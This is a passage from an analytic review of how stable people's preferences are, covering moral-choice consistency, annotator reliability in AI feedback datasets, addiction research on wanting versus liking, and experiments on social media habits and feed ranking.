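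Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data on risk preference from 33 panels with more than 575,000 respondents, covering 358 measures. People's reports of how willing they were to take risks, or how often they did risky things, were more stable over time than their choices in behavioural tasks such as gambles. Stability also depended on age and the kind of risk. Different measures agreed poorly with one another, so the questionnaires may be measuring something different from the gambles, rather than measuring the same thing more accurately.

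People answering a questionnaire summarize many past occasions and can remember what sort of person they take themselves to be, whereas people choosing between gambles make a single decision each time, which may depend on a passing thought or a miscalculation. Preference labels are more like the gambles. An annotator may care about honesty just as much from one year to the next and still waver over which of two replies to a worried patient is more honest. Stable values therefore don't guarantee stable labels, though they do give a developer something to check the labels against.

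### Choosing who gets a kidney

In 2024, Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people make the same moral choice twice, using decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. They had fewer than 50 participants. The cases people disagreed about also tended to be the ones on which individuals changed their own answers.

Keswani and colleagues ran a larger study with a similar design. They showed members of the public pairs of hypothetical patients and asked who should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including years on the waiting list, years of life the transplant would add, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Each time, the researchers shuffled the order of the facts and which patient was on the left, to stop people recognising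 the repeated pairs.

The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They did so least when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts were evenly divided.

Based on the formula in the paper, these percentages appear to count answers that differ from a person's own most common answer. That makes them closer to p than to 2p(1 − p), so any two of a person's answers to the same question would disagree roughly 11% to 32% of the time. This measure also makes people look more consistent, because whichever answer they give more often counts as their view. Someone who tossed a coin on all six occasions would differ from their own most common answer only about 34% of the time on average. The rate for people facing the hardest cases was 20%, more than half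 of that.

Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often if they took more facts into account and, to a lesser extent, if they took longer to answer. They argue that the changes are therefore not just random noise. But random noise would produce at least part of this pattern. When a person's scores for the two patients are close, a smaller random change is enough to reverse the choice. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore predicts more reversals in these harder cases, even for someone whose preferences never change.

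There is better evidence that people's decision rules really changed over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions differed more when the sessions were further apart. Some difference is inevitable with only 60 choices per model, but that alone should produce about as much difference between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart. The correlation between time and agreement was only −0.12, so the drift was slight for most people.

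Some participants were much less steady than others. About 150 had both unsteady answers and unsteady models. This group used the most facts and kept changing how much weight they gave them. A similar number were steady on both measures, and they relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, or getting tired and taking a shortcut, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

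The researchers also trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. The 16-point gap came from small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices. The 5-point gap came from a version of GPT-2, an old language model, trained on everyone's choices together, which made more errors for every group. Some of the gap would remain even if the AI had learned what people value, because even a perfect model of what a person usually chooses will be wrong whenever that person chooses differently.

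When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the least steady group rose as people made more choices. This rise was clear for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would not make predictions worse over time, so either these people's priorities were changing or their later answers were becoming noisier.

Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took just over eight days. Over years, people's answers might change more, or people might settle on a view and keep it. The participants were also laypeople whose choices between invented patients had no consequences, whereas transplant doctors have training and must live with their decisions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. If people who changed their answers more often were also more likely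 to drop out, which Jenke and King identify as a risk in all panel surveys, the study understates how often people change their answers.

The data also suggest some caution about Keswani and colleagues' proposal to ask people for their reasons. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings matched their actual choices least well among people with steady answers, who relied on few facts but said they had considered more. The difference between groups was only just significant, but together with the choice-blindness experiments it suggests that a person can choose consistently without being able to say how.

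### Consistency tests on AI feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in data collected to align AI systems. They divide annotators' responses into four types and would treat each differently. They would discard or down-weight non-attitudes, and improve the questions that produce constructed preferences. If a rating results from a confusing task or careless reading, which they call a measurement artifact, they would fix the task or screen the annotators. Only genuine preferences and real disagreements between people would go straight into training. To tell the four types apart, they propose repeating items later, rewording them, changing their order, and checking whether a person takes a similar position on related items.

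PRISM is a public dataset in which people talked to chatbots and scored the replies out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

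These proportions are weak evidence about feedback in general, because all 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also classified the cases partly by subject, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, which helps explain why every greeting was classed as a non-attitude. Some greetings may have been rated inconsistently because PRISM participants scored several opening replies side by side, and a plain "Hi there!" can look fine beside three dull replies and poor beside a lively one. The rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear. It is 20% of matched pairs of ratings in the main analysis but 55% in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold and 15-point cutoff.

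The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. It doesn't include exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used pairs of similar requests. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate ranged from 5% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for a pair about overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. In four other pairs, one request was meant to be clearly worse. People rated it at least 15 points less harmful than the milder one in 8% of cases, though a single researcher had decided which was worse.

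### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer might drop unreliable annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by 13 points out of 100.

The more consistent half of annotators rated requests as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by 13 points on average. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, between six and seven points. To get verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure is close to the share one gets by adding the 17 and the 11, although no developer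 would apply both filters at once. Some close verdicts would also flip if a developer dropped half the annotators at random, so a comparison with random halves would show how many of the 17 changes are related to consistency.

More importantly, "inconsistent" here describes how widely a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, not whether they gave the same request two different ratings. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured the variation in each person's ratings within a theme. They then divided it by the variation expected from the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random. A score near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate a request.

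Two annotators might rate the harm of five requests about privacy, ranging from an innocent question about how schools keep records to a plan for stalking someone. If one rates all five at 95 and the other rates them 5, 30, 50, 80 and 95 according to how dangerous they seem, the first will look much more consistent. But the second may have read more carefully, and might give exactly the same ratings next month. A filter that measures consistency this way favours people who condemn a whole subject, which could be part of the reason why the annotators it keeps give higher harm ratings.

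A filter based on true repeats would be fairer, but it could still remove people who see both sides. In the kidney study, the people who changed their answers most also weighed the most facts. Someone who cares only about how many years of life a transplant adds will nearly always give the same answer twice, while someone who also cares about dependent children and time on the waiting list has more close calls to make. Dropping the second person would make the data more consistent, but the AI would learn a cruder view of who deserves a kidney. Some of the participants who changed their answers were probably careless, though, because those whose decision rules also shifted between sessions answered faster than those whose rules stayed the same.

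Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. In their analysis, inconsistency varied more between themes than between annotators, and age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted it. This is a reason to look at the questions before the annotators, since replacing annotators won't help if most of them waver on a particular kind of request.

They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. At 5%, this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch somebody who is clicking at random but not to rank ordinary annotators. If a person truly changes their answer 20% of the time, a test with 20 repeats could easily give an estimate anywhere from 5% to 35%. The repeats would be more useful if they were pooled across annotators for each item.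 If people switch in both directions on an item, a developer can record it as close to a tie and keep the judgements of those who found it difficult.

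## Clinical and laboratory studies of addiction

Someone who takes heroin every day but wants to stop could pass any test of whether their choices are consistent. Addiction researchers try to find out why people like this keep choosing the drug, and whether they enjoy it or think it worth having.

For much of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. But cocaine is addictive though it causes only weak withdrawal, and people often relapse months after withdrawal symptoms end. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, proposed another explanation, which they called incentive sensitisation. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence gathered since then.

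### Wanting more without liking more

Robinson and Berridge's theory separates wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. They argue that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces wanting when it acts in the mesolimbic system, a pathway that starts in the midbrain. Dopamine there makes a reward, or anything that signals one, hard to ignore and attractive to approach, sometimes without any conscious desire. The dominant view in the 1980s was that dopamine produced pleasure.

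On this account, addiction begins when a vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with gaps in between. Genes or past stress may make them vulnerable. Their dopamine system becomes sensitised, so the same dose releases more dopamine. The brain also learns to associate the drug with its surroundings, until a lighter, a street corner or even a vivid thought of using can set off a burst of wanting. Sensitisation doesn't strengthen the separate circuits that produce pleasure, so the person can want the drug far more without liking it more. Withdrawal fades within days or weeks, but sensitisation can last for years. That would explain why a patient who leaves a clinic feeling well can relapse after running into an old dealer.

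According to Robinson and Berridge, 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs in their twenties later stop on their own. Their theory is instead about people who keep wanting a drug after sincerely deciding to give it up.

### Experiments that separate the two

Rats can't report pleasure, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and his colleagues expected rats without dopamine to lose their pleasure in sugar. They used a toxin to destroy 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas, and the rats stopped eating, drinking or seeking any other reward. Yet the rats still showed the usual signs of pleasure when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths.

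A fixed reflex wouldn't explain how the dopamine-depleted rats responded to sweetness, because they could learn to dislike a sweet taste and then gaped at it. Their lip-licking alone could have been a reflex, since even rats without a working forebrain do it. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food without showing more signs of enjoying it, which also supported the theory.

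In a more extreme experiment, researchers used light to stimulate neurons in rats' amygdala, a region that can activate the wanting circuits, whenever the rats came near a metal rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after a shock or two, but these rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the reverse. The rod experiment shows that an animal can want something that only hurts it, but not that human addiction usually works this way. Robinson and Berridge suggest that, in at least a few extreme cases of addiction, people may want a drug that they don't like at all.

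The clearest human example is an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any feeling or change in heart rate, and the users said both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more. Anyone inferring their preferences from their behavior would conclude that they preferred the cocaine button, although they insisted they had no preference.

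People with an addiction often still enjoy the drug. Over ten years, drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. The theory requires only that wanting grow more than liking, so asking people whether they enjoy something won't show whether they are addicted to it.

Opioids are a harder test of incentive-sensitisation theory because most of the early evidence came from stimulants such as cocaine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, describe an experiment in which rats could give themselves fentanyl. One group had continuous access for six hours a day, while another had it for five minutes in every half hour. The second group took less fentanyl overall, but their motivation to get it increased more and stayed high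 for at least six days after access ended. Since less of the drug should mean less withdrawal, this favours sensitisation over withdrawal as the explanation. But in a similar experiment with heroin, the rats with intermittent access took more of the drug, so withdrawal might explain their extra motivation.

The human evidence on opioids is more limited. In two brain-scanning studies of long-term heroin users who were taking methadone, an opioid injection released no measurable dopamine, even though heroin made them euphoric. Robinson and Berridge reply that the scans took place 24 hours after a methadone dose, when tolerance may hide sensitisation. They add that the method detects only large changes, since it takes roughly a fivefold rise in dopamine to shift the signal by 10%. Two other studies did find dopamine release in people who were not dependent on opioids.

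These are reasonable replies, but the theory becomes hard to test if a negative result can always be blamed on timing or an unsuitable setting. Robinson and Berridge do make a prediction that could count against them, which is that opioid cues should trigger stronger mesolimbic responses in people who keep relapsing than in recreational users who can stop. So far, researchers have mostly compared heroin users with people who don't use it. *Drug Cues Trigger Corticolimbic Hyperreactivity in Heroin Users* discusses one such study, with 32 users and 21 healthy volunteers. Drug pictures activated the users' reward areas more than food pictures did, and the volunteers showed the opposite pattern. The scans measured blood flow rather than dopamine, and familiarity with the drug might explain some of the difference.

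### Compulsions caused by Parkinson's drugs

Some treatments for Parkinson's disease come close to an experiment that would be unethical to run, giving people an addiction to see what happens. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which can have devastating financial and legal consequences (Gatto and Aldinio, 2019, *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease. A Brief and Comprehensive Review*). Such habits are unexpected in people with Parkinson's, whom *The role of dopamine in risk taking* describes as generally cautious, punctual and not given to seeking novelty.

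In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. They found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour in 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey unrelated to the chatbot dataset also called PRISM, found a much higher overall rate, about 45%. Binge eating affected 23.2% of patients, compulsive shopping 15.1%, hypersexuality 11.7% and pathological gambling 4.2%. The total also included obsessive hobbies and overuse of Parkinson's medication, which helps explain why it was so high. All of these behaviours were more common in people taking an agonist than in those who had never taken one.

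*Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates that between 2.6% and 34.8% of Parkinson's patients have impulse control disorders. The estimates may vary partly because a single survey misses people whose disorder starts later or has already ended. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed patients over time. Among those with no impulse control disorder at the start, about half of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist developed one within five years, compared with about one in eight of those who had never taken the drugs.

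Doctors didn't assign agonists at random in these studies, and they tend to give them to younger patients, who are more prone to compulsive behaviour anyway. But similar compulsions have appeared in people who take agonists for restless legs or a pituitary tumour, so Parkinson's disease isn't necessary for them to develop. The behaviour also tends to disappear after people stop taking the drug. Corvol's team saw it fade gradually, and in the European survey most types of compulsion were less common in people who had stopped taking an agonist than in those still taking one.

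In a small 2010 study by Christina Rabinak and Melissa Nirenberg, five of 26 patients who reduced their agonist developed withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety, depression and craving for the drug. All five had already had compulsive behaviour, so the patients who most need to stop may find it hardest. Stopping may also make their movement worse.

No one persuaded these patients that gambling was worthwhile, and in many cases the desire went away when they stopped taking the drug. This is close to an induced preference, though the drug doesn't determine what people will want. Robinson and Berridge describe a woman with Parkinson's who received electrical brain stimulation along with L-dopa, a medicine the body turns into dopamine. In the first weeks she was euphoric and fell in love with two neurologists, but over time her new desires narrowed to a persistent shopping addiction. Other patients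 take far more L-dopa than their doctors prescribe. They want it more than other patients do without necessarily liking it more, as incentive sensitisation predicts. However, *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* describes the mechanism as still not well understood, and weaker self-control may also contribute.

### How craving changes a price

The economist George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how craving affects people's judgement in a 2007 study led by Gary Badger. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) summarises the results. For eight weeks the researchers followed 13 people dependent on heroin who were taking buprenorphine, a substitute opioid. They offered them real choices between various sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine, either of which they would receive five days later. The participants made some of these choices just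 before taking their current dose, when they were craving it, and others just after.

People dependent on opioids put a median value of $60 on a future extra dose when asked just before a dose, and $35 when asked just after one. The extra dose would arrive when their next regular dose was overdue, so they would want it equally whichever answer they had given. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues note that people dependent on opioids tend to discount delayed rewards more steeply than others do, but impatience can't explain the gap between $60 and $35 because the money and the extra dose would arrive on the same day.

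Badger and colleagues conclude that people who aren't craving underestimate what craving will be like. When participants were craving and could have the extra dose immediately, they valued it at $75. If that shows how they would feel in five days, the $60 answer was the better prediction, which counts against the alternative explanation that craving makes people overestimate future craving. With only 13 participants, though, the median is a single person's price, and one or two unusual participants could shift it noticeably. All of them were also in treatment, so the amounts might be quite different for people still using heroin.

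*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* (Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether craving makes people value everything more or only things connected with drugs. It analysed results from 29 people taking methadone. Each participant rated 40 snacks and household items for desirability and for how much they brought drugs to mind. The researchers then chose 12 items for each person, making sure the drug-related ones weren't more desirable overall. Participants bid up to $15 for these items in two sessions, one soon after taking methadone and the other about a day after their last dose. One bid from each session was binding.

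When participants craved opioids more than they usually did, they bid more for items they associated with drugs, especially when several units were on offer. Biernacki and colleagues conclude that craving didn't increase bids for unrelated items, but the figures in their main table, taken at face value, imply a smaller increase for those too. Going from no craving to the maximum would add about $0.70 to a bid for an item unconnected with drugs and $1.90 to a bid for a strongly connected one. Adjusting for the timing of the methadone dose raises these increases to about $1.60 and $2.40. Craving seems to raise bids more for drug-related items, but the effect may be less exclusive to them than the paper's summary suggests.

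Reducing craving also seems to help people use less. *Craving and personal functioning as mediators of extended-release buprenorphine efficacy* reanalyses a randomised trial in which patients on long-acting buprenorphine had about 13% more opioid-free days than those on standard medication. Reduced craving appeared to account for part of this benefit. However, the trial assigned only the medication at random, so something else that changed along with craving could be responsible for that part.

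### People who stop

A change in circumstances can help people stop being addicted, which suggests that addiction doesn't simply overpower them. In the early 1970s the sociologist Lee Robins followed up American soldiers who had served in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and easy to get. Hall (2016) reports that 34% had used heroin there and 20% had symptoms of dependence. Robins found that about half of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam used narcotics again at home, but only 5% became addicted again in the first ten months, and 12% within three years. Hall gives the first-year figure as 1%, which appears to be a share of all soldiers rather than of those who had been addicted.

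The men had left behind the places and people they associated with heroin, as well as the war and the cheap supply, so the result fits both a theory in which cues drive addiction and one in which people respond to price and opportunity. They also had a strong incentive to stop, because after mid-1971 the army made soldiers pass a urine test before flying home. Their recovery doesn't mean that addiction acquired in Vietnam was always mild. *The impact of Vietnam service on heroin-addicted veterans* compared heroin-addicted veterans who had served in Vietnam with those who had not. Over five years of follow-up, the typical course of treatment was similar in both groups.

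Population surveys also find that most people who become dependent on a drug eventually recover. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a large American survey that half of people dependent on cocaine are no longer dependent after about five years, compared with about 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. They put the lifetime chance of remission at 99% for cocaine, 91% for alcohol and 84% for nicotine.

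These figures are probably too optimistic for people with severe addictions, since surveys can't include people who have died and easily miss those who are homeless or in prison. Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues traced 581 men who had entered a compulsory treatment programme for heroin addiction in California in the early 1960s. After 33 years, nearly half were dead, and about a fifth of those interviewed tested positive for heroin. These men had come through the courts, so their outcomes were probably worse than average.

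Trials of contingency management, in which patients receive rewards for clean drug tests, give stronger evidence that incentives reduce drug use. A 1996 trial led by Kenneth Silverman randomly divided 37 methadone patients who also used cocaine into two groups. The first group received vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples, and the vouchers increased in value with each consecutive clean test. The second group received vouchers on a similar schedule regardless of their test results. Nine of the 19 patients in the first group stayed off cocaine for at least seven weeks in a row. In the second group, only one of 18 stayed off it for more than two weeks.

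Both groups received vouchers, so the difference came from having to earn them. The people who stayed off cocaine could evidently refuse it when they had a good enough reason that day. They presumably already had more important reasons, such as their health and families, but those benefits were distant and uncertain, while a voucher was immediate. The effect of vouchers tends to shrink after the payments end. In 2021 Meredith Ginley and colleagues combined 23 trials and found that patients who had received such rewards still had 22% higher odds of being abstinent, typically about six months after the payments ended. A voucher can therefore change someone's choices without necessarily reducing how much they want the drug.

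### Disease or choice

In 2016 Nora Volkow, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, joined George Koob and Thomas McLellan in arguing that addiction is a brain disease. They argued that repeated drug use dulls the response to ordinary rewards, makes people more sensitive to stress and drug cues, and weakens the brain circuits involved in self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that cues become more powerful and that self-control can suffer, but reject the idea that a shortage of dopamine leaves people unable to feel pleasure. They also point out that the reduction in dopamine receptors seen in some drug users may be a result of heavy use rather than its cause.

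The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009) that people with addictions choose the same way everyone else does, but badly. On any given day, using the drug may seem better than not using it, even though a month without it would be better than a month with it. Someone who decides one day at a time can keep choosing the drug, and may stop when a job or a child makes them consider the longer period. Heyman considers an action voluntary if its consequences can influence it, and the remission figures and voucher trials show that drug use meets this standard.

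The Parkinson's patients are harder for Heyman to explain. A man who has ignored casinos for forty years and starts gambling after a new prescription hasn't learned anything new about gambling's harms and benefits. A choice theorist can say that the medication made gambling seem more attractive, but then needs something like incentive sensitisation to explain how. Choice theory also has difficulty explaining why someone who has compared life with and without the drug, chosen abstinence and kept to it for a year should relapse at the sight of a syringe.

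The disease view does not easily explain why so many people recover without treatment, or why a modest voucher can get people to stop using drugs when concern for their own survival did not. Markus Heilig and colleagues replied in 2021 that surveys include many mild cases and that a disease can remit or respond to a person's circumstances. That is true, but if remission and persistence are both consistent with a brain disease, calling addiction a brain disease predicts very little by itself. Volkow's account is more useful where it makes specific predictions, such as which brain changes should precede relapse.

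Robinson and Berridge propose a middle position in which an urge can be compelling without being irresistible. They compare it to a starving person's hunger, which the person might resist many times but probably not every time. Someone with a 99% chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, would have only a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. Almost every decision would look like a free choice to abstain, but a relapse would still be more likely than not.

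### What people value when they are craving

If offered either $50 or an extra dose in five days' time, Badger's typical patient would choose the dose before taking their medication and the money afterwards. These were deliberate judgements with real consequences, so craving can change what people judge to be worth having, as well as what they do automatically when they see a cue. The cocaine users who pressed a button they considered worthless show that behaviour can also change without a change in judgement.

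The change in judgement can be brief. Biernacki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers made healthy people crave a particular snack, and half of the increase in what they would pay for it disappeared in under an hour. A person's considered view of the drug may not change at all. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind*, a philosophical paper, notes that incentive sensitisation can make the drug outrank everything else whether or not the person consciously endorses that ranking. Some people are content with their addiction, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished them from unwilling addicts. Years of drug use may also change someone's friends, work and plans until their considered view changes as well, and experiments lasting days or weeks can't show how often that happens.

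Judgements made when calm are sometimes worse than those made while craving. Shortly after a dose, a patient may feel sure that he can safely visit a friend who still uses heroin. He would better predict how hard it will be to refuse if he were craving, but his calmer judgement is probably a better guide to whether he wants to keep using at all. The designers of a system that learns from his choices would need to account for his state when he made them, and decide whether the system should predict his behaviour or help him live as he wants to.

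## Field experiments with phones and social media

Many people say they use their phones more than they want to. Few of them have anything as severe as a heroin addiction, and the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses doesn't list social media addiction as a disorder. But economists can look for two features of addiction in ordinary users: habit, meaning that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, meaning that people use more of it than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured the two separately in an experiment from March to July 2020 (*Digital Addiction*, 2021).

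The participants were American adults with Android phones, recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. They installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the 1,933 people in the analysis averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps.

### Paying people to use less, and letting them limit themselves

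For three weeks, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps, up to $150. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

This is evidence that the behaviour is habitual, but not that the habit is bad. A pianist paid to skip practice for three weeks might also play less afterwards, but that wouldn't mean she had been practising too much.

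To look for self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants, chosen independently of the payments, a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the app closed. Depending on their version of the feature, people could then get more time immediately, after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit, so people who expected to stick to their plans anyway had little reason to set one.

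Yet 89% set limits low enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits during the last three weeks of the experiment, well after the final survey. Allcott and colleagues call these limits binding, but people often overrode them. Over 12 weeks, access to the limit feature reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and about half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. The limits would have cut 53 minutes a day from people's earlier use if they had been strictly enforced.

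People only partly foresaw their own behaviour. Those in the control group underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. People who knew about the payments three weeks ahead could have made the paid period easier by cutting down early. They correctly predicted that using less would have a lasting effect, but they hardly cut down before the payments began.

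### Where the figure of 31% comes from

The paper's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, a figure calculated by combining the two parts of the experiment. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. At that rate, it would take about $2.68 an hour to reduce use by one hour a day. Limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have. The model treats that $1.09 as temptation, an extra attraction that people feel while using an app but don't count when they plan ahead.

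Habit increases the effect of temptation. The results after the payments ended imply that each one-minute reduction in a three-week period directly reduces use by about 0.34 minutes in the next period, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Those reductions lead to further reductions, so a lasting cut eventually grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.49), or nearly two. Temptation's effect therefore grows from 24 minutes to 48, which is 31% of 153.

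If habit worked this way, the effect of the limits should have grown during the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. The 16% is a measured effect, while the 31% comes from a model that predicted this change in the wrong direction. The true figure could still be higher than 31%, because the model assumes that limits remove all temptation, and people who override their limits are evidently still tempted. However, the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and simply offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect.

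In a 2026 policy brief also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song stress how much people differ: they estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that these estimates could be different now, because short video feeds have spread widely since 2020 and may be among the most engaging features of social media.

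### Leaving Facebook for a month

In an earlier experiment, Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). They first asked 2,743 users how much they would need to be paid for this, and the median answer was about $100. Among those who had asked for less than $102, they then randomly chose some to pay to deactivate their accounts, while the rest stayed on Facebook.

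Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the median to the 54th percentile. People who left also knew less about the news. In a later experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that staying off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

Several weeks after the 2018 experiment, people who had left Facebook were using its app 23% less than those who had stayed. They still wanted to be paid to go without it again, but they asked for less. So the price people name before trying life without Facebook may overstate what it is worth to them. But Facebook may also have become less valuable to the participants while they were away, if their friends had got used to reaching them in other ways. Since the experiment left out everyone who asked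 for $102 or more, it can't show whether the people who said they valued Facebook most would have felt better without it.

### Staying because everyone else does

People can use something too much and still be better off with it. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of a single platform's value range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Researchers usually estimate this value by asking people how much they would need to be paid to leave while everyone else stays, so part of the amount may be compensation for being left out.

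*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments, with real incentives, on how the value American college students place on TikTok and Instagram depends on whether other students use them. Students put a dollar value on giving up a platform alone, and then on having other students at their university give it up too. In a 2023 version of the paper, they wanted an average of $59 to quit TikTok on their own and $47 to quit Instagram. But they would pay an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to be off TikTok, and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram.

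These answers are consistent. A student may think TikTok wastes her time but think it worse to be the only one who hasn't seen what her friends are talking about. A time limit, which might help someone who uses the app out of habit, would only make her miss more. She could decide carefully every morning to stay on TikTok, stick to that decision all day, and still wish nobody had the app. A system that learns from individual choices can't detect this wish, because no individual can choose a world without TikTok.

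The averages hide differences among users. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, an online article about the research, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users are worse off because of the platforms. Some students may have been willing to pay because they thought the apps were bad for other people. If so, their payment was more like a donation than a measure of how the apps affected their own lives.

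### What people engage with and what they ask to see

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with what users say they want, in a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

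Overall, readers slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and the gap was 0.75 among political tweets. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 on each measure, and made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17.

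Twitter's tests had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their feed. So a company that maximised engagement would show people more of the political tweets they say they don't want. For other tweets, the study gives no sign that engagement and stated preferences conflict.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated most highly. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore make their feeds more comfortable but not fairer. Each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show whether people would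 have stayed happy with it.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American X users with their general values, such as tradition and caring for others. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express values the users held, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, however, the algorithm tended to promote ones expressing values the users held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. This mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

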